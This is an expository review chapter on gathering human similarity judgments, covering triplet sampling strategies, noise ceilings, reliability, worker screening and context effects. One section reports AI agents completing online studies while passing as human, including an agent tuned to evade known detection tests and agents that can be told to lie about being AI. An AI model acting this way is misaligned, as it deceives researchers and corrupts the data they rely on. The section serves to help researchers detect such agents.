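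The adaptive methods predicted new answers no better than random sampling. Uncertainty sampling may have been slightly better at finding each shape's nearest neighbours, but the difference was too small to be sure. Repeating the experiment led to the same conclusions.

In simulations with random errors, uncertainty sampling had clearly beaten the other methods. Jamieson and colleagues suspect that the algorithms don't work well with real human answers, although they couldn't rule out a bug in their software. The task also left little room for improvement. The shapes differed in only one property, and by the 3n log2(n) rule about 440 random triplets should have been enough for a map in three dimensions.

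Adaptive sampling did better with a larger and more varied collection. Canal and colleagues used 3,000 photographs of food and asked 192,000 questions, some chosen at random and others adaptively. Their method, InfoTuple, scores a question by what it would reveal about all the items in it, whereas the crowd kernel considers only the reference item. For the same total answering time, the adaptive questions led to better predictions on 1,200 held-out triplets. High costs limited the experiment to the early part of the learning curve, so it doesn't show whether random sampling would have caught up.

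Adaptive sampling also worked well in a different task on NEXT, where people chose the funnier of two cartoon captions to help find the best of 25. Two of the adaptive methods estimated the top captions' scores with about half the uncertainty of random sampling, which suggests that they needed only a quarter as many answers for the same precision. These methods could drop captions that were clearly losing, but a similarity map needs a position for every item. Adaptive sampling may therefore save more answers when a developer uses preference labels to find the best of a few outputs than when a researcher maps similarity.

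### Using features to choose questions

An adaptive method often starts badly because it chooses its first questions using a map based on very few answers. Existing descriptions of the items can help. In *Active Perceptual Similarity Modeling with Auxiliary Information*, Heim, Berger and colleagues (2015) built a model that first learns how much weight to give each feature, then adds free coordinates for whatever the features miss. It chooses questions that should reduce uncertainty about both the weights and the coordinates.

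To test it, the researchers asked workers about all 296,310 possible triplets for 85 photographs of shoes. Three workers answered each one, and the researchers kept the majority answer. This gave them a real answer for any question a method might select. They took the features from an image classifier and reduced them to three numbers per shoe.

Adaptive sampling did only slightly better than random sampling on the shoes, with or without features. Even this small advantage may be an overestimate, since a majority of three answers is more reliable than the single answers a researcher would usually buy. The advantage was larger for 73 photographs of food with ratings for tastes such as sweet and salty, but the methods could choose only from the roughly 36 percent of possible questions that had answers.

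Features helped more consistently than adaptive sampling did. They reduced errors on both collections even when the questions were random. For the shoes, they also prevented the poor start that the crowd kernel's adaptive method otherwise had. A researcher who already has useful features should probably add them to the model before building an adaptive system.

*Active metric learning and classification using similarity queries* (2022) trained neural networks to place items in a space based on their features. The training used adaptively chosen questions about which of several items was most like a reference. The networks outperformed recent methods that choose triplets adaptively.

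### Comparing everything with a few landmarks

A landmark design sets most of the questions in advance by comparing how far items are from a few chosen items, called landmarks. *Landmark Ordinal Embedding* (Ghosh, Chen and Yue, 2019) uses d + 3 landmarks. For each landmark, it compares random pairs of other items to estimate how far every item is from the landmark, up to an unknown constant. The geometry of the landmarks determines these constants, and the distances then determine each item's position.

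Ghosh and colleagues proved that on the order of d⁸n log n answers are enough to recover an embedding of n items in d dimensions to within a bounded average error. The factor d⁸ is 256 in two dimensions, 6,561 in three and about 3.6 × 10^14 in 66. They believe a better proof could reduce this factor considerably, so the bound shouldn't be used to set a budget.

They aimed to save computing time, and they accept that their method needs more answers than other methods. In a simulation with 100,000 items in two dimensions, other methods took about six times as long to reach the same accuracy, but the simulation used more than 200 million answers. The method therefore suits website click records better than paid judgments. A landmark version of Jamieson and Nowak's method also needed nearly as many questions as ordinary sorting.

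### The ImageNet collection

Roads and Love used adaptive sampling on a much larger scale, with 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, a collection widely used to test image classifiers. If the photographs had been chosen at random, most screens would have shown nine unrelated things, such as a fire engine, a banana and a squid, and people's choices would have been close to arbitrary.

The researchers began with 1,000 photographs, one for each class, and added the rest once the map of those had settled. They collected answers in batches, which they built as follows:

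1. Fit three embeddings to the answers so far, holding back a different 5 percent each time.
2. Pick 828 central photographs, favouring those with uncertain positions and those that had rarely been in the centre.
3. For each, build 10,000 possible screens from its 500 nearest neighbours and keep the three with the most expected information.
4. Add 828 "confirmation" screens, each with two near neighbours and six photographs from farther away.

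The confirmation screens guard against early mistakes. If the map wrongly puts a photograph of a dog among boats, the algorithm will keep comparing it with boats, and no answer can show that it belongs with dogs. A confirmation screen may include a dog from elsewhere on the map, and people's choices can then move the photograph toward the other dogs. The researchers also restarted the worst of the three embeddings before each new fit, so that one bad map could not keep influencing which questions were asked.

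The published collection has 384,277 screens from 5,572 people. The embedding was stable for the first 1,000 photographs but not for the full set. When two embeddings were fitted to the same data, their similarities correlated at 0.81 for the smaller set and 0.62 for the full one. The collection shows that adaptive sampling is feasible for 50,000 items, but we can't tell how many judgments it saved because Roads and Love did not collect a random sample of the same size for comparison.

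### When random sampling is the better choice

Adaptive sampling also requires software that responds quickly enough to avoid keeping workers waiting. People notice delays of more than about 0.4 seconds, and after allowing for the internet connection, Jamieson and colleagues had only 0.05 to 0.1 seconds to process an answer and choose the next question. Choosing questions in batches removes the time pressure, but the later questions in a batch are chosen from an outdated map. A random list of questions needs no such software, and any number of people can work through it at once.

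Answers to randomly chosen questions are also easier to reuse. An adaptive collection contains many hard questions about whatever one model was uncertain about, so it doesn't represent questions in general. Accuracy on a held-out part of it can't be compared with accuracy on random questions, and the bounds in the previous section may not apply. Reweighting the answers can't fully correct for this if some questions had no chance of being selected. Landmark answers have a similar problem. Ghosh and colleagues used them to find a starting point for another method but left them out of the final fit, because that method needed randomly chosen triplets.

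Random sampling is the better choice when there are only a few dozen items, when the map has few dimensions, or when the data will be a public dataset with many possible uses. It is also better at the start of any collection, before there is a reliable map. If the items have known categories, the researcher can write a list of questions in advance that includes more comparisons within each category. This should give part of the benefit of adaptive sampling without the software.

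Adaptive sampling is worth trying when there are thousands of items, fine distinctions matter and the budget covers only a few dozen answers per item. The researcher should still ask workers some random questions throughout, to provide a fair test set and check the map. In the NEXT experiment with shapes, about a fifth of the answers served as such a test set. Collecting a second random sample during a pilot, the same size as the adaptive one, would show whether adaptive sampling reduces the number of answers needed.

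## Measuring how reliable the answers are

An embedding's accuracy on held-out answers is hard to interpret without knowing how predictable people's answers are. To measure reliability, researchers can ask different people the same question, ask one person the same question twice, compare the similarities from two halves of the group, and refit the embedding to see how much it changes.

### Agreement between people

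Suppose people are asked which of three items is the odd one out, and 60 percent choose the table, 30 percent the wine and 10 percent the tomato. A model that always predicts the table is right 60 percent of the time, and no model can do better. The noise ceiling is the average of this top share over many questions. Some studies instead report how often two people agree, which here would be 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1², or 46 percent. That figure is lower than the noise ceiling, so a good model can beat it.

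To estimate the two ceilings for the full THINGS collection, 68.74 and 67.67 percent, Hebart and colleagues put two sets of 1,000 random questions to about 40 people per question. Each ceiling has an uncertainty of about 1.1 percentage points. With the embedding's accuracy at 64.13 percent and guessing at 33.33 percent, the share of the distance from guessing to the higher ceiling that the embedding covers is

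(64.13 − 33.33) / (68.74 − 33.33) = 30.80 / 35.41 = 87 percent

With the lower ceiling, the share is 90 percent.

The true share is probably a little higher, because this method overstates the ceiling. It treats the most common answer in the sample as the best prediction, even if that answer was the most common only by chance. If three people guess at random, the top answer gets 63 percent of the votes on average, and with 40 people it still gets about 41 percent. The error is much smaller when a question has a clear favourite, and Hebart and colleagues describe it as slight in their data.

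A researcher with fewer repeats can correct for this by leaving each person out in turn and using the most common answer among the others to predict that person's answer. The ceiling is the share of correct predictions. This estimate tends to be too low, since the most common answer among the others may not be the true most common answer, so the two estimates together give a range for the ceiling.

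### One person asked twice

The THINGS researchers also showed workers some questions twice within the same 20-question task. The ceiling within a person was 86.34 percent, about 18 points above the ceilings between people. This is an upper bound because the second showing came only 16 to 20 questions after the first, or about a minute at the usual pace, so some workers probably remembered their first answers.

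A longer gap between repeats gives a better test of consistency. In the study of distorted landscape photographs, Haghiri and colleagues had three people answer the same 2,000 anchored triplets in a laboratory on three separate days. Each person's answers matched their own majority answer 89 to 91 percent of the time. But each answer counts toward the majority it is compared with, so someone guessing at random would average 75 percent.

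Many reliability figures need a similar correction. *Perceptual dimensions of wood materials* reports four answers to each of 1,218 triplets. All four agreed on 47 percent of the triplets, three agreed on 36 percent, and the answers were tied on 17 percent. The study counts the first two groups, 83 percent of the triplets, as consistent. The table compares the results of the three studies with what guessing would produce.

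| Study | Measure | Result | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects (THINGS) | Share of the top answer among about 40 people | 68–69% | 41% |
| Distorted photographs | Match with the person's own majority of three | 89–91% | 75% |
| Wood materials | At least three of four answers agree | 83% | 62.5% |

Repeated questions can also show whether the layout affects the answers. In the wood study, swapping the two choices on the screen changed the answer in only 5 percent of cases.

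### Reliability of the similarities and the embedding

Most researchers care more about the similarities they calculate from the answers than about any single answer. To measure how reliable those similarities are, they split the participants into two halves, build a table of similarities from each half and correlate the two tables across all pairs of items. With odd-one-out data, the similarity of two items can be the predicted probability that people keep them together, averaged over every possible third item. Researchers should split the data by person, because putting some of a person's answers in each half makes the halves look more alike.

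*Visual homogeneity computations in the brain enable solving property-based visual tasks* uses search times to measure how similar objects look. Sixteen people looked for an odd object among copies of another, and a slow search indicated that the two looked alike. Across 496 pairs of objects, the average search times from the two halves of the group correlated at 0.91.

Each half had only eight people, so the average of all 16 should be more reliable than that. The Spearman-Brown formula estimates the reliability of a group k times as large from the correlation r:

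reliability = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With r equal to 0.91 and k equal to 2, the formula gives a reliability of 0.95. With the same r and k equal to 1/8, it gives a reliability of 0.56 for one person. Averaging 16 people can therefore turn noisy individual measurements into a very reliable table, as long as the noise differs from person to person.

Easy distinctions, such as animals versus tools, can inflate the correlation, so the researcher should repeat the calculation within each category. *Human Object-Similarity Judgments Reflect and Transcend the Primate-IT Object Representation* did this after comparing the similarity tables of 16 people, and found that people also agreed on finer distinctions within most categories.

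A researcher can test how stable an embedding is by fitting it again and comparing the similarities it predicts. In the wood study, the best VICE model had nine dimensions. The similarities from the next four models, which had between five and nine dimensions, correlated with those from the best model at 0.92 on average, so the exact number of dimensions made little difference to the similarities.

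Refitting an embedding to the same answers tests only the fitting procedure, because every fit includes the same careless workers' answers. Fitting separate embeddings to the answers from two halves of the participants also tests whether the result depends on who took part.

### What averaging hides

Averaging removes random errors, but it also removes consistent differences between people. When answers split evenly over whether a tomato is more like a lipstick or a tennis ball, everyone may be choosing at random, or half the people may always go by colour and half by shape. The average is the same in both cases. Asking each person again would distinguish the two cases, because people would repeat their answers half the time if they were choosing at random and every time if they were consistently using colour or shape.

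The gap between the two kinds of ceiling in THINGS suggests that much of the disagreement there comes from differences between people, even allowing for workers' memory of their earlier answers. A model of the average person can't predict those differences, however many answers the researcher buys.

One participant in *Human Object-Similarity Judgments* arranged the objects by shape, while the others mostly arranged them by category. That person's answers were not careless, but they would look like a little noise in an average across 16 people.

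THINGS contains too few answers per person to map each worker's view separately. Its workers gave an average of 381 answers each, for 1,854 objects. Hebart and colleagues told the journal's reviewers that studying individual differences would require a different way of sampling questions. One option is to have fewer people each answer many questions about a smaller set of objects.

### How many repeats to buy

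The precision of a noise ceiling depends mainly on how many different questions are repeated. With 1,000 questions, the THINGS ceilings had an uncertainty of about 1.1 points. With 100 questions, it would be about 3.4 points, which is too imprecise to show whether a model has a few points left to gain. A reasonable plan for a collection of 50,000 answers is to put 200 random questions to 20 people each. This uses 8 percent of the answers, compared with 2.7 percent in THINGS, and should estimate the ceiling to within about two and a half points. The repeated questions can also serve as the test set if the researcher leaves them out of the fitting.

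To measure how consistent each worker's answers are, researchers only need to repeat a few questions, preferably in a later session. If there is only one session, they can ask those questions near the beginning and again near the end.

Repeated questions are less useful for improving the embedding. The simulations described earlier favoured new questions when there were many items, and experiments with real workers have mostly found the same. For *Label Aggregation for Crowdsourced Triplet Similarity Comparisons*, Li, Endo and Kashima collected 20,000 anchored triplets for each of two sets of 50 photographs, one of food and one of scenery, and had 20 workers on a Japanese crowdsourcing site answer each triplet. They then fitted embeddings to small samples of the answers and tested how well the embeddings predicted the majority answer among all 20 workers.

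They compared ordinary stochastic triplet embedding with a version that also estimates how reliable each worker is. If a is the distance from the reference to the first item and b the distance to the second, the new version predicts that a worker will choose the first with probability

P = σ(w(b² − a²))

The number w is high for workers whose answers fit the map and close to zero for workers who seem to guess. The ordinary method sets w to 1 for everyone, and on the invented map it gives a penalty of 22 to the claim that the tomato is closer to the table than to the milk. If the same claim comes from a worker with a w of 0.1, the penalty is 2.3, and the answer moves the points much less. Some versions of the model also estimate how hard each photograph is to judge.

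The table shows the effect of doubling the number of answers from 10,000, either by asking new questions or by repeating the old ones.

| Photographs | Method | 2,000 questions, 5 answers each | 4,000 questions, 5 answers each | 2,000 questions, 10 answers each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | Ordinary | 82.8% | 84.8% | 83.9% |
| Food | Workers weighted | 84.9% | 86.3% | 86.2% |
| Scenery | Ordinary | 82.0% | 84.0% | 83.6% |
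| Scenery | Workers weighted | 83.8% | 85.7% | 85.7% |

Under the ordinary method, asking new questions helped more than repeating old ones. When workers were weighted by reliability, the two helped about equally, perhaps because extra answers of either kind help show which workers are reliable. Weighting also improved accuracy about as much as doubling the number of answers did under the ordinary method. It adds no expense, only computing time, but the researcher must record which worker gave each answer.

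These collections had only 50 items, and 2,000 questions already cover a set of that size quite well. With thousands of items, new questions should have a clearer advantage. Weighting also risks moving the embedding further towards the majority view, because a worker who sincerely sees the items differently gets a low weight, just as a careless one does.

### Screening out careless workers

The usual way to find careless workers is to mix in questions with obvious answers. Haghiri and colleagues put 20 of these in each Mechanical Turk session and excluded anyone who got more than four wrong, which removed 7 of 60 sessions. The check seems to have worked well, because the same seven sessions came last when the researchers ranked the sessions from one of their experiments by how well an embedding could predict the answers.

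Using more check questions makes it harder to pass by guessing. Someone who guesses between two options on every question has a 19 percent chance of getting at least 4 out of 5 right, but only a 0.6 percent chance of getting at least 16 out of 20 right. Even 20 checks often miss people who are careless only part of the time. Someone who guesses on half of the questions and answers the others correctly would get at least 16 right 41 percent of the time.

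The check questions should have obvious answers that nobody could sincerely dispute. Otherwise, the check will remove people for having an unusual view of similarity, and the remaining answers will make people look more consistent than they are. For the same reason, researchers should set the exclusion rules before they look at the results.

The THINGS researchers relied on workers' behaviour instead. They excluded workers who

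- were too fast in at least five tasks of 20 questions, with over a quarter of answers in under 0.8 seconds and over half in under 1.1 seconds
- gave unusually repetitive answers over at least 200 questions
- reported more than three different ages

The median answer took 2.8 seconds, so workers could answer much faster than usual without breaking the speed limits. The rules removed 14.8 percent of the 5.5 million answers. The researchers had collected an extra 10 percent because they expected to lose some. A worker who did only one or two tasks could not fail the first two rules, however carelessly they answered, so a collection with many occasional workers also needs check questions.

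Even with screening, an online study is not as good as a laboratory one. Haghiri and colleagues ran their experiment in both settings, with the same kind of photographs and questions. In the laboratory, participants sat in a dark room at a fixed distance from the screen and practised on 100 triplets first. Embeddings predicted the laboratory answers about five percentage points better than the Mechanical Turk answers, and the gap was more than ten points for the hardest people to predict.

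The maps from the two groups still looked very similar, and an embedding fitted to one person predicted a second person's answers almost as well as the second person's own embedding did. For judgments like these, an online study with more participants is probably a good substitute. But the comparison dates from 2019, before workers could get their answers from a chatbot.

### AI answers passed off as human

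Researchers now have to worry about participants who copy answers from a chatbot and about AI agents that complete whole studies. *How online studies must increase their defences against AI* points out that ordinary checks don't stop a capable agent because they were designed to catch inattentive people. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built an automated respondent that passed 99.8 percent of quality checks in 6,000 trials. These trials didn't measure how many agents are taking part in real studies.

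Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) provide the best comparison of recruitment websites in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They tried 12 tests on AI agents and on 211 people they met in person, and kept the five that agents often failed but people rarely did. The most effective test flagged typing that was too fast, too even or otherwise unlike a person's. Others used instructions in transparent text, which only a machine would read, or questions that an AI system can answer but most people can't. The table shows how many respondents failed.

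| Source of respondents | Failed the typing test | Failed any of the five |
|---|---|---|
| People met in person | 0.0% | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 1.5% | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 3.8% | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 5.4% | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 7.9% | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 9.5% | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics panel | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| Mechanical Turk, through CloudResearch | 37.0% | 41.0% |

Some who failed the tests may have been people who looked up answers or pasted text. The tests could also have missed some agents, although they caught every agent whose designer didn't know the tests. A designer who did know them built an agent that was never caught. It took 22.5 minutes per survey and cost $6.23 to run, while the survey paid $1.

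Mechanical Turk also did badly in an earlier study. In the summer of 2025, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran the same short survey on Prolific and Mechanical Turk for *A Penny for Your Prompts*. They suspected 8 percent of respondents on Prolific and 84 percent on Mechanical Turk of using AI to write their answers, mainly based on signs of copying and pasting. Many of the studies in the earlier sections, including THINGS, recruited people through Mechanical Turk, but their results don't show what a researcher would get there now. The site stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026.

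Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) directly measured how often Prolific workers use ChatGPT for studies. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, they matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 weekly users with their Prolific records. Although 68 percent of these workers had used ChatGPT for a study at least once, it contributed to only 1 percent of their 712,930 submissions. The rate did not rise noticeably between December 2022 and February 2026. The true rate of AI use may be higher, because most of these workers also used other AI services, which the study did not cover.

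Much higher figures usually come from studies that ask people to write. In a survey of researchers, *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) found that 44 of the 100 who had collected free text from crowd workers had seen AI-generated answers. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* reports that 45 percent of people in a Prolific pilot copied or pasted something on a page with an open question. Copying or pasting is weak evidence of AI use by itself, because people also do it for other reasons.

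### What this means for similarity tasks

Workers have little reason to ask a chatbot about each odd-one-out question, because sending it three photographs takes longer than clicking on one. An agent or script that completes the whole task is a more likely problem. Workers can use AI on similarity tasks even though these involve no writing. About half of the AI-assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues found included choices, ratings or other fixed answers, which Prolific's detector for AI-written text does not cover.

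Clicking also leaves less evidence than typing, so researchers can't use the most effective test in Zhang's study with a similarity task alone. They can add one or two short questions that require a typed answer, and record the keystrokes. Minimum response times are not enough to screen out AI users. In Xu and Malkin's survey, suspected AI users took a median of about ten minutes, compared with six for everyone else, although the difference could have been due to chance.

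AI answers may also be harder to notice in reliability figures than careless ones. Random clicking lowers agreement between people, but copies of one AI model tend to agree. Suppose 60 percent of people give the most common answer to a question. If random guesses replace a tenth of the answers, that share falls to about 57 percent. If the replacements come from a model that always gives the most common answer, it rises to 64 percent, which raises the noise ceiling and makes the data look more reliable.

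Supposedly human answers that come from a model are an especially serious problem for research on representational alignment, because they can make the model seem more like people than it is. If a model agrees with people on half of the questions, and a tenth of the supposedly human answers come from that model, the measured agreement rises to 55 percent.

As simple precautions, Xu and Malkin recommend asking people not to use AI and then asking at the end whether they did. In their tests of commercial browser agents in February 2026, one agent refused every version of the survey, another refused whenever the survey asked for human answers only, and a third still completed 7 of 30 attempts at that version. The agents that finished a survey usually admitted to being AI when asked. People who build their own agents can tell them to lie, so asking about AI use is only a partial defence.

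A video question may also help. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites a test in which 98 percent of Prolific respondents passed a video check, compared with 17 percent of AI agents. However, the audio and visual tests in Zhang's study were not among the five most effective. Zhang and colleagues advise researchers to change their tests regularly, because designers who know the tests can prepare their agents for them.

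Researchers should also limit how many answers one worker can give. In Sehgal's study, 5 percent of the workers accounted for 64 percent of the AI-assisted submissions. The busiest worker in each of Li and colleagues' collections gave 19,950 answers, or 5 percent of the total, so a single AI agent in that position could noticeably change the embedding. After collection, researchers can fit the embedding with and without the suspicious workers' answers and report whether the similarities change.

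According to *What is the 100% Human Guarantee?*, Prolific gives researchers credit worth twice the cost of any submission that its own bot checks flag. The study must use one of a few supported survey tools with those checks turned on, so a custom-built similarity task may not qualify. Researchers receive no credit for bot submissions that the checks miss.

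## People, contexts and concepts that one embedding does not fit

Honest, consistent answers can still produce a misleading embedding. An embedding gives each item the same position for all people and situations. That works poorly if people compare the same items differently in different situations, or if they consistently disagree with one another. An embedding also can't cover concepts the researcher left out of the collection.

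### Similar in what respect?

The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued in 1972 that calling two things similar means almost nothing until someone says in what respect. At an airport, an onlooker may compare suitcases by colour and shape, a pilot by weight and a passenger by owner, and all three can be right about which suitcases are alike.

Counting shared properties doesn't show which items are more similar if any set of items, however arbitrary, counts as a property. The five items on the invented map form 2^5 = 32 sets. The tomato and the milk are both in eight of these, because each of the other three items can be in or out. The same is true of the tomato and the chair, and of every other pair, so someone has to decide which properties matter before one pair can be more similar than another.

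A researcher can make that decision in the instructions. *Disentangling objects' contextual associations from perceptual and conceptual attributes* (Kim, Quek and colleagues, 2026) did this with 190 of the THINGS objects and 695 students in Sydney. Some students picked the two items that looked most alike, some picked the two most alike in concept (with hints about use and function), and the rest picked the two they would most likely find together. Under the last instruction, the right answer for a parrot, a chick and a tractor was the chick and the tractor, because a farm may have both. For each instruction, one group saw photographs and another saw words. When the researchers mapped the six groups' similarity tables, the word and photograph versions of each instruction lay close together, so the instruction seems to have mattered more than the format.

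However, each respect in which people compare objects needs its own answers. Each group gave between 17,170 and 29,750 answers, so every pair of objects came up only about three to five times per group. Naming the respect makes sense when the researcher knows what the embedding is for, but it is harder for a public collection with many possible uses.

### Evidence against a fixed distance

Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, gave 69 Israeli students 21 pairs of countries in which one country was more prominent than the other. Of these students, 66 preferred to say North Korea is similar to China rather than the reverse. Two other groups of 77 rated the same pairs on a 20-point scale, and the second group saw each pair in the opposite order. On average, the students rated the less prominent country as more similar to the prominent one than the other way round.

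Tversky proposed that people compare lists of features instead of measuring a distance:

similarity of a to b = θ × (shared features) − α × (features only a has) − β × (features only b has)

Each bracket is the total prominence of the features in it. People concentrate on the subject of the comparison, so α is larger than β. Suppose the features North Korea and China share total 5, those only North Korea has total 2, and those only China has total 6. If θ is 1, α is 0.6 and β is 0.2, North Korea's similarity to China is 5 − 1.2 − 1.2 = 2.6, but China's similarity to North Korea is 5 − 3.6 − 0.4 = 1.0. A distance is the same in both directions, so it cannot match both numbers.

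The asymmetry should disappear when a question has no direction. Someone choosing the most similar pair among three items has no reason to treat either member of a pair as the subject, so α and β should be equal. Anchored triplets have a direction, so answers with China as the reference may not fit those with North Korea. Tversky accepted that symmetry holds in many settings and is a useful approximation in many others.

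The wording of a question can also matter, because people seem to give more weight to shared features when they judge similarity and more to distinguishing features when they judge difference. In one of Tversky's experiments, people compared two pairs of countries, East and West Germany, and Ceylon and Nepal. In one group, 67 percent chose the Germanys as the more similar pair, while in another group, 70 percent chose them as the more different pair. People may therefore answer "which is the odd one out?" and "which two are most alike?" differently, although the usual models treat these as the same question. A researcher should use one wording throughout a collection.

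Tversky also reported that the other options on a list can change which items seem alike. He asked people which of three countries was most similar to Austria and varied only the third option.

| Third option | Chose Sweden | Chose Hungary | Chose the third option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | 49% | 36% | 15% |
| Norway | 14% | 60% | 26% |

He argued that the third country changes how people group the others, and therefore which features they notice. But Sweden and Norway may instead have split the vote. Someone who thinks Austria resembles the Nordic countries can choose only Sweden from the first list, but Sweden or Norway from the second. Sweden got 49 percent from the first list, and Sweden and Norway together got 40 percent from the second, so a split vote could explain most of Sweden's 35-point fall. With 35 people per list, the remaining nine points amount to about three people.

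Evers and Lakens (2014), in *Revisiting Tversky's diagnosticity principle*, repeated the experiments with larger groups and preregistered analyses. They also asked people to rank the options, because a split vote can't change whether Sweden ranks above Hungary. Choices shifted in the direction Tversky predicted by 4.75 percentage points on average, but the rankings showed no sign of a real change in similarity. FORRT's *Features of similarity*, an entry in an atlas of replication studies, puts the remaining effect at 0.41 percent, which is not statistically significant. This context effect therefore gives little reason to abandon a fixed embedding, and the effect of naming a respect, as Kim and colleagues did, gives a better one.

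Preference labels have a similar weakness. Medin, Goldstone and Markman (1995) note that early researchers on similarity and on decision making assumed that people reduce everything to a single quantity, which was distance for similarity and usefulness for decisions. Experiments soon showed the limits of both assumptions. The Bradley-Terry model also puts every output on a single scale, so context effects alone are no reason to prefer preference labels to similarity judgments.

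### Letting the context set the weights

Nosofsky's reply to Tversky was to keep each item's position but let the context change how much each dimension counts. With two dimensions, food and redness, the squared distance between two items is

w₁ × (difference in food)² + w₂ × (difference in redness)²

If the first coordinate is food and the second is redness, the tomato is at (1, 1), milk at (1, 0) and a lipstick at (0, 1). If both weights are 0.5, the tomato is equally far from the milk and the lipstick. If the context draws attention to colour, so that redness has a weight of 0.8 and food 0.2, the tomato's squared distance is 0.8 to the milk and 0.2 to the lipstick.

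Changing the weights can also explain judgments that no fixed map fits. In *Networks of Emotion Concepts*, people rated *love* as very similar to both *missing* and *forgiving*, but *missing* and *forgiving* as very different from each other. On a fixed map, two points close to a third can't be far apart. The three judgments are compatible if each pair makes people think of a different dimension.

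Goodman's point holds even under this reply, because choosing the weights specifies the respect in which things are similar. Someone still has to work out the right weights for each new context. In April 2026, *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* tested whether a model could learn to work them out from a photograph. The researchers used judgments on ImageNet photographs, in which a person saw a central photograph with eight others and picked the two most similar to it. They combined those two with each of the six unchosen photographs to make six odd-one-out questions, with the unchosen photograph as the odd one and the central photograph as the context.

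In one example, the three photographs showed a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart, and the central photograph showed a deer. The person picked the photographs of the dog and the cart, which both contain animals. The context-sensitive model also paired these two, but a model with fixed similarities paired the two vehicles and made the dog the odd one out.

The method starts with an existing vision model, which turns each photograph into a list of 768 numbers, x. A small network then turns the central photograph's list into a matrix A, and the similarity of photographs i and j is

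s(i, j) = xᵢᵀ A xⱼ

If A leaves every list unchanged, this is an ordinary dot product. Otherwise, A strengthens some directions in the embedding and weakens others. As in SPoSE, a softmax turns the three similarities into probabilities. The researchers trained the network on about a million of the questions and tested it on about 126,000 others.

They tried six vision models, including three that some of the same researchers had already adjusted to match human similarity judgments. After training on the same questions, the versions with fixed similarities answered 46 to 60 percent correctly, and the context-sensitive versions answered 54 to 69 percent correctly. Context sensitivity improved each model by 7 to 10 percentage points, and the three already adjusted models gained about as much as the others.

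This comparison favours the context-sensitive model because people chose the photographs most similar to the central one, which the fixed models were not given. A fairer comparison would use a fixed embedding to pick whichever of the three photographs is least like the central one. The conversion also assumes that the two chosen photographs resemble each other, but a person might choose one for its colour and the other for its shape. The results show that a model can use the central photograph to predict people's choices, but they do not show how much of the gain requires similarities that change with context.

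### Averaging over many contexts

The odd-one-out task instead treats the third item as the context. Zheng and colleagues chose many varied objects partly so that each would appear in as many of these contexts as possible. *Core dimensions of human material perception* applies the same idea to 600 images of materials, and defines the similarity of two images as the probability that people put them together, averaged over all possible third images. People judged chrome to be similar to moonstone when the alternative was paper, but not when it was tin.

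The average depends on which items the researcher includes. On the invented map, the tomato and the milk are the closest pair when the third item is the table or the chair, but not when it is the wine. If people always chose the closest pair, the similarity of tomato and milk would be 2/3. If the researcher replaced the table and the chair with two more drinks close to milk, the similarity would fall to zero, although nobody had changed their mind about either.

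Averaging therefore answers Goodman only for a particular set of items, and the respects that matter are those that often distinguish items in that set. This works well for everyday objects. The THINGS embedding uses fixed positions and covers 87 to 90 percent of the distance from guessing to the noise ceiling, so the changes that a fixed embedding can't represent must be fairly small for random questions. Averaging may work less well when one unusual context matters a great deal. For example, a household robot must distinguish bleach from lemonade even if most of its training questions were about the shape and colour of bottles.

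### Noise and stable disagreement

If people match their own earlier answers much more often than they match other people's, they must differ from one another in stable ways. Such differences are behind the gap between the two kinds of ceiling in THINGS.

Marti, Wu and colleagues, in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts* (2023), used this reasoning to estimate how many versions of a common concept exist. They recruited 1,799 American online workers and assigned each one a single animal or politician. Each worker answered 36 questions about it, such as whether a finch is more similar to a whale or a penguin, and answered each question twice. Workers gave the same answer both times on 88 percent of the questions. The repeats came in the same session, so memory may have raised this figure.

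Marti and colleagues report average agreement between people of 50 percent, with a range of 33 to 62 percent across concepts. These can't be simple rates of agreement, because with two options even an evenly divided group agrees about half the time, and no concept could score 33 percent. The size of the gap is therefore unclear, but this doesn't affect the main analysis, which uses the answers themselves.

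That analysis sorts people into groups with similar patterns of answers. It favors fewer groups by default and adds one only if the answers justify it. The researchers set the expected noise so that two answers from the same group would match 88 percent of the time, which should keep ordinary inconsistency from creating extra groups. With 100 people per concept, they found 5 to 13 groups for each animal and 9 to 19 for each politician.

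Some groups in the population will have had no members in the sample. To estimate how many, Marti and colleagues borrowed a method that ecologists use to count unseen species. In its basic form, the number of missing groups is roughly

(groups with one member)² / (2 × groups with two members)

If a sample has ten groups, including four with one member and two with two members, the formula adds 16 / 4 = 4 and gives a total of 14. A refined version gave estimates from about 5 to 50. The researchers conclude that even common nouns have at least ten to thirty variants.

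A second experiment supports the general result. Another 1,000 people answered yes-or-no questions about features, such as whether a finch is smart, and the analysis found 6 to 11 groups for animals and 6 to 16 for politicians.

The exact number of variants is less certain. Groups with one member strongly affect the formula's estimate, and a worker who misunderstood the task could form such a group. The analysis also compares whole patterns of answers without examining why they differ. Two people may know the same facts about penguins, but one may give more weight to being a bird and the other to living in the sea. That single difference could change many of their answers and put them in separate groups.

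People also don't notice how much others disagree with them. Workers guessed that about two thirds of others would give the same answer, almost regardless of how many did. A researcher could make the same mistake when deciding which check questions are too obvious for anyone to dispute.

### Separate weights for people and groups

If people differ mainly in what they emphasise, Nosofsky's weights can describe people as well as contexts. Everyone shares the same item positions, and each person has a weight for each dimension. J. Douglas Carroll and Jih-Jie Chang published the best-known model of this kind in 1970. Its squared distance between items i and j for person p is

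the sum over dimensions f of w(p, f) × (x(i, f) − x(j, f))²

The weight for redness is large for a person who cares about colour and near zero for one who ignores it. The researcher can also give one set of weights to each group, such as chefs or speakers of a particular language. Later models find the groups from the answers.

Sharing the item positions across people greatly reduces the number of answers needed. The table compares the options for 50 people, 100 items and ten dimensions. It assumes about 6.6 triplets for each number the model has to learn, following the rough rule from the section on sample size.

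| Model | Numbers to learn | Triplets needed | Odd-one-out answers per person |
|---|---|---|---|
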